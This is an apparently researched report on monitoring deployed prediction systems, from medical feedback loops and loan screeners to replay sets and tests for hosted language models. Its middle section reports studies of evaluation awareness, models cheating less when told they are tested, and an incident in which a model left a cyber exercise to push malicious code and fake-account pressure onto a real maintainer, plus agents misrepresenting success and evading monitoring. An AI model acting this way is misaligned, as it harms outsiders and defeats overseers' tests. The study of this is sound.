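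The proof also depends on the model having a single yes-or-no feature, so that each prediction belongs to one kind of patient. Real models use many features and give the same prediction to different kinds of people. If a treatment raises survival by ten percentage points in half of the patients with a 40% prediction and lowers it by ten in the other half, the changes cancel out, as in the loan example, but within a single prediction. Calibration holds even though different people now survive.

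The AUC result does not cover the usual case, in which doctors have treated some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that to future work. Their theorem also gives no guarantee either way if a treatment helps some groups and harms others, although self-fulfilling predictions still appeared in their simulations.

If the hospital computes a control chart's limits from data collected after deployment, 20% survival among patients with fast-growing tumours becomes the reference level. The process is then in control, and the chart contains no earlier figure for comparison.

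### What retraining learns

Retraining can make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may use an ECMO machine, which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital excludes anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they go without ECMO and die. After retraining on those deaths, it predicts 0%. If better machines later made ECMO worthwhile for these patients, the hospital would have no data to show it.

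The opposite loop makes a useful model look inaccurate. Another hypothetical model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians prevent it with fluids and drugs, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Balcarcel and colleagues, who include van Amsterdam, note that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may appear the least accurate. Retraining is dangerous here too. If treatment has cut a 40% risk to 20%, a retrained model may predict 20%, clinicians may stop treating, and the risk will return to 40%.

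Sometimes a prediction affects the treatment but not the result. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, when the patient would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that these cases also matter, because they stop doctors from learning whether the prediction was right.

### Monitoring hospital readmissions

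Feng and colleagues, from the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA, provide the most detailed comparison of ways to monitor such a model. Their example is an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment after five days. The clinician sees both estimates and decides whether to schedule the appointment.

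Each patient then has a recorded outcome for only one of the two options. Clinicians who trust the algorithm tend to choose the option with the lower predicted risk, so the data on each option overrepresent patients who do well under it. This distorts the figures that the hospital used to approve the algorithm. Its positive predictive value, the share of predicted readmissions that occur, looks too low, while its negative predictive value, the share of patients predicted to avoid readmission who do, looks too high.

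One correction is to give more weight to cases where the decision was unusual for that kind of patient. If only one in five patients of a certain kind goes without follow-up, each patient without follow-up counts five times. This requires knowing the probability of each decision. A hospital that assigns follow-up at random knows the probabilities because it sets them. If clinicians decide, the hospital must first estimate the probabilities in a preliminary study, which works only if the records include every reason that affects both the decision and the outcome.

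Feng and colleagues crossed these two sources of data with three things that a CUSUM chart could check:

| What the chart checks | With clinicians' own choices | With randomised follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a minimum | Preliminary study; every patient could get either option; no unrecorded reasons | Every patient could get either option |
| Predictive values stay above a minimum in each chosen subgroup | The same, plus data to set each minimum | The same, plus data to set each minimum |
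| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any subgroup | No unrecorded reasons | No such assumptions |

The check for extreme predictions compares each estimate with what happened under the option the patient received, so it needs no weights. It is also the hardest check to interpret, because an alarm may mean that the algorithm has got worse or that it was never well calibrated for some small group.

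The team tested all six combinations on simulated patients, along with a naive chart that ignored the problem. They trained the algorithm on 5,000 patients and then froze it. After 500 more patients, the true risks suddenly moved 10 or 20 percentage points toward 50%, which made the algorithm's estimates too extreme. There were twelve scenarios in all, because the change affected outcomes either with or without follow-up, and it applied to everyone, to a subgroup the charts were already tracking, or to a subgroup that only partly matched the tracked one. The charts' limits allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

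The randomised version still favoured the algorithm's advice. When the algorithm expected follow-up to cut a patient's risk by 50 points, the simulated clinicians scheduled an appointment 95% of the time, and the randomised version did so 73% of the time. Without an appointment, such a patient would count as 21 patients in the first case and as fewer than four in the second. A chart that depends on a few patients with very large weights is noisy, so randomising helped most with the two checks on predictive values.

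Feng and colleagues plot how many simulated runs had raised an alarm by each point, but do not give average delays. Among the charts that allowed for clinicians' choices, the check for extreme predictions consistently detected the change soonest. Its lead tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. The ranking of the other two depended on who was affected. The naive chart was the fastest when everyone's risk changed, but that was because the measured positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began using the algorithm. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

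Randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, the less common option, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up, because it left fewer of them to observe. It made little difference to the check on extreme predictions. Feng and colleagues therefore consider that check, run on clinicians' own choices, a reasonable strategy for this algorithm. The simulation somewhat favours the charts based on clinicians' choices, because it assumes that the hospital knows almost exactly how clinicians choose and that no unrecorded reasons affect those choices.

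### Tests on real data

In an earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, some of the same researchers tried a simpler method, charting only patients who received no extra treatment (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022). They found that this works if the predictions and other recorded factors explain who gets treatment, or if any remaining bias stays constant. In their simulations, clinicians' excessive trust in the model substantially delayed detection when the change was greatest among high-risk patients, because clinicians treated nearly all of those patients and few were left to chart.

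The team also applied this method to hospital records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A version of the model that they left unchanged set off the alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated. The test used existing records, so clinicians were not responding to the alarms.

Gower-Winter and Krempl ask an earlier question: does a prediction affect the outcome at all? They propose assigning predictions at random, before anyone deploys a model, and comparing the results. If the outcome occurs with probability a under one prediction and b under the other, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

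N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

N is about 40 for survival rates of 40% and 20%, as in the radiotherapy example, and about 4,000 for rates of 6% and 5%. At this sample size, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about twice as many cases. The method also assumes that the effect is similar for everyone. If a prediction helps some people and harms others, the averages may match, so a negative result doesn't rule out feedback.

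Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset designed to study the effect. To test for it in real data, they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect in the men's section was so small that they detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000 records. Shopping for clothes is also very different from cancer treatment, where random predictions would lead to patients receiving treatments chosen at random.

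### Random approvals and other remedies

A lender can find its wrongful refusals by approving a few rejected applicants at random. With 400 refusals a day, a 1% sample is four loans. In the example, half of the people the old version refused would have repaid, and that share rises to 72.5% under the stricter version. About 45 random loans, or eleven days' worth, would be enough to detect the difference at three standard errors. The sample would add about two defaults a day to the usual 30, and the lender would still have to wait months or years to learn whether the loans were repaid.

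This remedy would harm borrowers too, because some would end up with debts they cannot pay. The lender could offer smaller loans or sample only people just below the cut-off, but it would then learn little about applicants further down from a sample near the cut-off.

A lender could learn about refused applicants without making risky loans by checking whether they borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But applicants who found another lender are probably better risks than those who did not, and they may have borrowed on different terms. Applicants whom every lender refused have no repayment record to check.

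In medicine, whether randomising is justified depends on the treatment. It may be acceptable to assign a follow-up appointment at random, but not to withhold antibiotics from a patient with suspected sepsis. Randomising is also hardest to justify for patients whom doctors almost always treat, where data on untreated patients are scarcest. A milder option is to randomise who sees the prediction and let clinicians choose the treatment.

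Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a large version of this, a cluster-randomised trial in which only some caregivers get the model. Comparing their patients' outcomes shows whether using the model helps, which no accuracy score can measure. Balcarcel and colleagues agree but warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A trial also tests only one version of a model, so a hospital would need to keep a comparison group to detect later changes.

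*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This slows the feedback loop that retraining creates, but leaves less data to train on. It can't help if the hospital always follows the model, because then no patient who is predicted to do poorly receives the treatment.

Recording which treatment each patient received is much easier, and the observational charts for the readmission algorithm need this record. In the radiotherapy example, the share of patients with fast-growing tumours who get treatment would drop from 100% to zero as soon as the hospital adopted the model. Their survival would fall three standard errors below its old level after about 55 patients and a six-month wait. Van Amsterdam and colleagues caution that such before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because other policies may change at the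 same time. They still think monitoring treatments and outcomes may sometimes be warranted, and they criticise guidance from the FDA and its European counterpart for concentrating on predictive performance.

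## What if the system can tell when it is being measured?

Suppose the lender checks its screener every month with 1,000 invented applications, and the screener always approves about 60% of them. None of the invented applications has a credit-bureau reference number. A screener that learned its rule from data may treat applications without a number differently from the rest, without anyone intending it. It could then start refusing every real self-employed applicant while the monthly chart stayed flat.

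A chart of test results describes a system's general behaviour only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. If a behaviour has probability p in tests and q in ordinary use, the test results depend only on p, so a larger test improves the estimate of p but not of q.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen deliberately created a gap between p and q. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company installed software in certain diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. The cars met the standard for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that standard in normal driving.

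From the start, the rule in these cars had one branch for tests and another for driving, and laboratory tests exercised only the test branch. The laboratory results could therefore mislead without any change to the rule. A regulator who charted them could have seen a process that was in control and within its specification.

Measurements on the road exposed the difference. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), of West Virginia University, drove three diesel cars over set routes while portable instruments measured the exhaust. *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, a summary by the ICCT, the clean-transport group that commissioned the study, adds that one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three also went through laboratory tests.

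On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Hills, traffic and speed all affect emissions, so regulators prefer the fixed conditions of a laboratory. Road tests are less precise, but that hardly matters when even the lowest figure is five times the standard. The study was also fairly cheap, with an award of about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

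The road study could show that emissions were high but not why. A defective part, or controls that engineers had tuned too closely to the laboratory routine, could also have raised them. The explanation came sixteen months later, on September 18, 2015, when the EPA issued a notice of violation. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published by California's air regulator, CARB, says the notice alleged illegal software in four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that about 482,000 cars were involved and that officials said Volkswagen had admitted using the software.

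### Can language models recognise a test?

Developers test language models before release, often in invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is in such a test, or its tendency to describe its situation as one. Developers don't have to program it in, because invented scenarios often differ from real use in ways a capable model can detect.

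In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. A human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

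The models in that study are well over a year old. The researchers also asked them directly whether they were looking at a test. A model that can answer this correctly may never consider the question while working on a task, and a model that does consider it may still behave the same way. The study therefore shows only that p and q could differ.

Developers have since looked for signs of awareness that models do not put into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scored readouts of the model's internal activity for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.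 cheema points out that the figure does not measure how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Awareness at that rate could make the model look much safer, slightly safer or worse than it is.

### Experiments that vary awareness

To measure the effect, researchers have to change the model's awareness and keep the task the same. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that when it suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. These results are evidence of a causal effect, although suppressing a signal inside a model may also disturb other things the model does.

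In a simpler experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice added an opening line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
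| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a developer had used only the version with the line, Fable 5.2 would have looked far more honest than its predecessor. Without the line, the difference was half as large. But peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the chart covers a single task. The line was the most telling of several changes from an earlier experiment, and it was much more explicit than the cues in most tests.

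*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides the main evidence against a simple link between awareness and good behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in production (real use). In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in production, so a chart of the test results would have made them look less safe than they were in production.

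Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, and the correct objective had the opposite effect from an incorrect one. The models that most often stated an incorrect objective had the largest gaps between tests and production. A model may do badly on a safety test because it misidentifies what the test measures, for example by treating it as a test of finishing the task at any cost.

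This may also explain why peralice's line that the benchmark measured agent behaviour had an effect, since it strongly hints at the objective. But the two experiments' results could equally differ because of the models or the tasks, since neither experiment repeated the other. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with production also depends on how closely the two sets of decisions match, and production may contain easier cases even when the type of decision is the same.

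### The AISI incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

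The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tests whether other models would do the same. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Another AI model simulated the internet's responses, so no action could reach a real person. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and recorded the main reason it gave when it did not.

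| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
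| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models attacked much less often after Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, so it could often work this out but seldom mentioned it. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

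### Why a low attack rate is ambiguous

A simple model shows why the test results fit both explanations. Let r be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test and holds back for that reason, and let m be its attack rate in the remaining runs. Then

measured attack rate = (1 − r) × m.

Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs. Very different models could produce that figure:

| Attack rate when the model does not recognise the test (m) | Runs in which recognition prevents an attack (r) | Measured attack rate |
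|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 1% |

In the last row, Opus 5 has the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5, and recognition accounts for the whole improvement. For that to be true, Opus 5 would have to recognise the test almost every time. This is a demanding condition, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The middle row has a less demanding condition, and in it the model has improved a great deal, but its attack rate outside recognised tests is still ten times the measured rate.

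Testing the same model in scenarios it does not recognise can separate these cases. If its behaviour has improved as much as the chart suggests, the attack rate should stay near 1%. If recognition explains the result, the rate should rise toward 60%. This need not take many runs. With a true attack rate of 10%, the chance of seeing no attacks in 29 independent runs is less than 5%. The hard part is confirming that the model has not recognised the test, because it can do so without saying so.

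Sorting the existing runs by whether the model mentioned a test would be easier but less informative. An implausible scenario may make a model suspicious and also be difficult to attack, so suspicious runs could contain fewer attacks even if suspicion had no effect. To isolate the effect of suspicion, the researcher has to vary the cues that suggest a test while keeping the difficulty constant.

The link between test awareness and conduct is not always simple in OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast, a news site reporting on separate tests by Apollo Research. GPT-5.6 Sol also attacked more often than GPT-5.5 in AISI's exercises, as we would expect if models hold back when they recognize a test. But GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles when it didn't attack, so greater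 skill could also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol attacked more.

AISI's other experiment gives some reason to doubt the lowest rates. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the original incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and had other models continue from there with simulated tools. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, although they had attacked in at most 1% of runs in the 100 exercises. Opus 5.5 did not attack, which the researchers think may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. The replay may have seemed more realistic because it came from a real incident. It also began with the attack already prepared, and a model may be more willing to finish an attack than to start one. The comparison therefore shows that the attack rate depends heavily on the situation, but not how much of the difference is due to models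 recognizing a test.

### Stated beliefs and their effects

A model may write that it is in a simulation and then attack, or write that it is in a test and then hold back. Neither statement proves that the belief caused the behaviour.

Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer it was attacking was part of the exercise. If that belief explained the attack, evidence against it should have stopped the model. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of the model's earlier work to include such evidence, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. It took about four edits on average before Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

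The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because the model's poor arguments all favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way.

Anthropic revised its account of a separate group of incidents for a similar reason. In July it said that Claude models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' stated beliefs. In one incident, making it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The stated belief therefore mattered somewhat, but it explained much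 less of the behavior than it seemed to.

A newer model that mentions a test and declines to attack might have declined even if it hadn't suspected one. When Opus 5.5 holds back, it may do so both because it suspects a test and because it judges the attack to be out of scope, and a reader cannot tell from the transcript alone how much each reason matters.

A system that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse in a test than in real use. In 89% of AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly said that the results from its tools were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought no one could be hurt. Anthropic saw a similar difficulty in its simulated copy of an incident, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated.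 Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 called real targets simulated.

### Realistic tests and records of real use

Building a test from real use can make it more realistic. OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. In a study with GPT-5.4, OpenAI used this method to predict whether various kinds of unwanted behaviour would become more or less common after release. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts and about 50% for guessing. OpenAI also found that context from real conversations seemed to reduce awareness of being tested significantly.

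Agents are harder to test on saved conversations because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs. If the new model takes a different action from the old one, the saved record does not contain the result, so it has to be simulated. Old conversations also reflect current use, so they contain few rare situations and few of the things people will do only with a more capable model.

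Measuring behaviour in real use avoids the need to invent a scenario. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them, and severe cases of evading monitoring about as often. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the agents of Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so the rates may not apply to other users. A reviewer also has to judge whether an agent misrepresented its work, whereas a portable instrument in a car measures nitrogen oxides directly.

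Ordinary records are also less useful for rare behaviour. If a dangerous action had appeared in none of the 8,600 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,900 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent with many millions of sessions could take the action thousands of times. Few users would give the agent a suitable opportunity, so developers still need invented scenarios such as AISI's.

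A developer can estimate the gap between p and q for common decisions by comparing test results with deployment records, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track that gap. If it stays small across several versions of a model, the developer has some reason to trust the test for similar decisions in the next version, although a new model may recognise tests that earlier ones did not. A small gap on common decisions is also little evidence of a small gap on a rare one, such as whether to attack a stranger's software project.

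Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for AI models. The West Virginia team needed only cars, instruments and public roads to check Volkswagen's laboratory results, but AI companies hold the records of how people use their models, and privacy usually prevents them from sharing real conversations with independent researchers. OpenAI has tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations, as a substitute for its own records, but such a collection cannot show what a company's current users are asking its agents to do.

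## Which tests reveal a changed decision rule?

Tests for a changed decision rule differ mainly in how much access to the system they need. A lender that owns its loan screener can split up the figures it already collects, rerun old applications through the software, and look inside the model to study how it reaches each score. A customer of a hosted AI model has less access but can still send it questions and compare the replies.

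### Charts by subgroup

Charts by subgroup need only the decisions and a few facts about each applicant. A chart of salaried applicants alone would almost certainly have caught the new loan rule on the first day, because their approval rate jumped by about nine standard deviations. But charts by region would have shown no change if the north and the south had the same mix of salaried and self-employed applicants, because each region's approval rate would have stayed at 60%.

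Adding charts makes it more likely that one of them uses the right split, but also produces more false alarms. Twenty independent charts with limits at three standard deviations produce a false alarm about every 19 days. To get back to one every 370 days, the lender would have to widen the limits to about 3.8 standard deviations.

Smaller groups are also noisier. With only 50 salaried applicants a day, a jump from 60% to 80% has a 44% chance of crossing three-sigma limits on the first day, and a 10% chance of crossing the wider ones. The lender also cannot chart every combination of characteristics, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, about one for each daily applicant.

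A signal may also come from a change in the applicants rather than in the rule. If a recession weakens the finances of self-employed people, an unchanged screener will approve fewer of them. To rule this out, the lender has to run the same applications through the screener before and after the suspected change.

### Replay sets

A replay set is a fixed collection of saved cases that someone runs through a system repeatedly to compare its decisions. The lender might save 300 past applications exactly as the screener received them, along with the screener's decisions, and run them again after every release. The applications are identical each time, so any difference in the decisions must come from the system. If an unchanged screener always gives the same decision on the same application, a single different decision proves that something in the system has changed.

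The necessary size of the set depends on how rare the flips are. Suppose a change flips a fraction f of all cases, and the lender chose m replay cases at random. Each case has a 1 − f chance of keeping its old decision, so

P(no flip in the replay set) = (1 − f)ᵐ.

If a change flips 1% of cases, 300 replay cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If it flips one case in 1,000, the same chance requires about 3,000 replay cases. The new loan rule reverses at least a fifth of all decisions, so 14 replay cases would be enough.

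Running the same 300 cases every night does not improve these odds, because a change that affects none of them tonight will affect none of them tomorrow. A fresh random sample gives the lender another chance to detect the change, but the lender must keep a working copy of the old version to get its decisions on the new cases.

The replayed cases also have to take the same route as real ones. A replay on a developer's own copy of Claude would have missed the routing error of August 2025, which occurred before requests reached the model. A replay on the right route could still have missed it, because only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 were misrouted at first. An auditor would have needed about 370 requests for a 95% chance of at least one reaching the wrong servers, and could have detected the error only if the resulting reply was noticeably worse.

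The lender should compare the screener's decisions as they stood before the loan officer reviewed them. This comparison, like a chart of the officer's overrides, exposes a fault that would not show up in the final total.

### Counting every flip

Analysts often compare two versions on the same cases with McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It uses the number of cases that changed in one direction, b, and the number that changed in the other, c. The statistic is

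(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the lender replays 1,000 applications, and the new version approves 100 that the old one refused and refuses 100 that the old one approved. The statistic is zero, although a fifth of the decisions changed.

McNemar's test is correct here as a test of whether the approval rate has moved. It measures only the net change, however, and the same is true when b and c count right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right. The compressed builds of Cloudflare's Clef model, which the earlier comparison of flips and accuracy covered, give these results:

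| Compressed build | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | McNemar statistic | All decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 126 | 104 | 2.1 | 264 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 241 | 208 | 2.4 | 520 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 436 | 430 | 0.04 | 1,000 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 762 | 560 | 30.9 | 1,502 |

Only the last build passes 3.84. The Q4_K_M build has by far the lowest statistic, although it changed the second-highest number of decisions.

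To find a changed rule, the lender should count all the flips and then sort them by group and direction. In the loan example, the sorted list could show that every newly approved applicant is salaried and every newly refused applicant is self-employed. Sorting also helps separate a systematic change from scattered close calls.

When two versions of the system decide the same case differently, the difference does not show which version was right. Someone has to judge the case, and the lender may not know whether refused applicants would have repaid unless it approves some of them at random.

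### Systems whose answers vary

A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a single changed answer doesn't show that the decision rule has changed. To set a baseline, the lender first runs the unchanged system twice on the replay set and counts how often the two runs disagree. After a suspected change, it checks whether new answers differ from old ones more often than the two baseline runs did.

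Suppose the baseline is known to be 5%, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 8%. With a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of paired cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03]² ≈ 380.

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% test and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If the lender has to estimate the baseline from a separate sample of the same size, each sample needs about 830 cases. The baseline runs should cover different days, servers and restarts, because a restart alone changes a few decisions in some systems.

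Counting disagreements can still miss a large change. Suppose the old version approves a borderline applicant half the time, and the new version always approves that applicant. Two runs of the old version disagree half the time. One run of the old version and one of the new also disagree half the time, so the disagreement rate stays the same.

Running the new version twice as well solves this problem. If the old version approves an applicant with probability p and the new one with probability q, then

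disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions = (p − q)².

In the example, two runs of the new version never disagree, so the average within versions is 0.25 and the difference is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The difference is zero only if p and q are equal. Because it is a square, it is never negative, so a gain for one applicant cannot offset a loss for another when the lender adds up the results.

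### Testing every night

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm about once in 20 tries when nothing has changed, so a lender that runs one every night should expect about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged system. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, each of 365 nightly tests must use a level of about 0.014%. This stricter level raises the number of paired cases needed each night from about 380 to about 1,160.

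The lender could instead plot the nightly disagreement rate on a CUSUM chart, which accumulates evidence across nights. It would set the decision limit by the average run length, which already accounts for repeated testing. A system that always decides the same case the same way needs no correction for repeated testing, because it produces no flips until something changes.

### Comparing the text of hosted models

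Customers of a hosted language model can use the same comparison of disagreement within and between versions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended it to whole passages of text. The auditor needs a trusted reference, which might be a copy of an open model running on the auditor's own hardware, or answers that the same service gave earlier. The test has five steps:

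1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect roughly ten answers to each from the reference.
2. Collect the same number from the service.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Add the average match within the reference answers to the average match within the service's answers, and subtract twice the average match between the two sets.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

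For example, suppose that two reference answers match at six positions on average, and so do two service answers. If a reference answer and a service answer also match at six positions on average, the result is 6 + 6 − (2 × 6) = 0. If they match at only five, the result is 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2.

In simulations with answers of up to 50 tokens, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had quantized or watermarked a model. (Watermarking slightly biases word choice so that software can later identify the text.) The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model.

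Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one model as served by one company, and the sample covered four Llama models at nine companies. Each audit used up to three sets of prompts and cost less than a dollar. The researchers divided the significance level by three to allow for testing on multiple sets. Eleven endpoints differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the weights Meta had published. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

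The test can show that the answers differ, but it doesn't measure whether they are worse. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

Because the test compares each position separately, it can also miss changes in how words are combined. Suppose the old version answers "approve, safe" half the time and "refuse, risky" the other half, while the new one answers "approve, risky" and "refuse, safe" equally often. Every word is as common in its position as before, so the expected result is zero, even though the new version approves what it labels risky and refuses what it labels safe. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be zero for two different distributions. They also tried versions that can detect any difference given enough data, but those needed many more answers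 to detect the common changes.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a service is running the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied it to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that the test checks equality only on the samples the auditor collected and does not certify the service.

### Tests that need one token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper test for services that reveal some of the model's probabilities. The auditor sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because other customers' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic. So the auditor repeats the request, averages the values for each token, and measures how far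 the averages have moved since an earlier period. Shuffling the samples, as in the text comparison, shows whether a shift of that size could be due to chance.

One letter is enough because most changes to a model, such as further training or compression, alter nearly all of its internal numbers. This slightly shifts almost every probability the model assigns, including those for what follows an "x".

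Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed only slightly, and used the AUC to compare how well each method separated changed models from unchanged ones. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and the test from Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect even a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with the test from Gao and colleagues.

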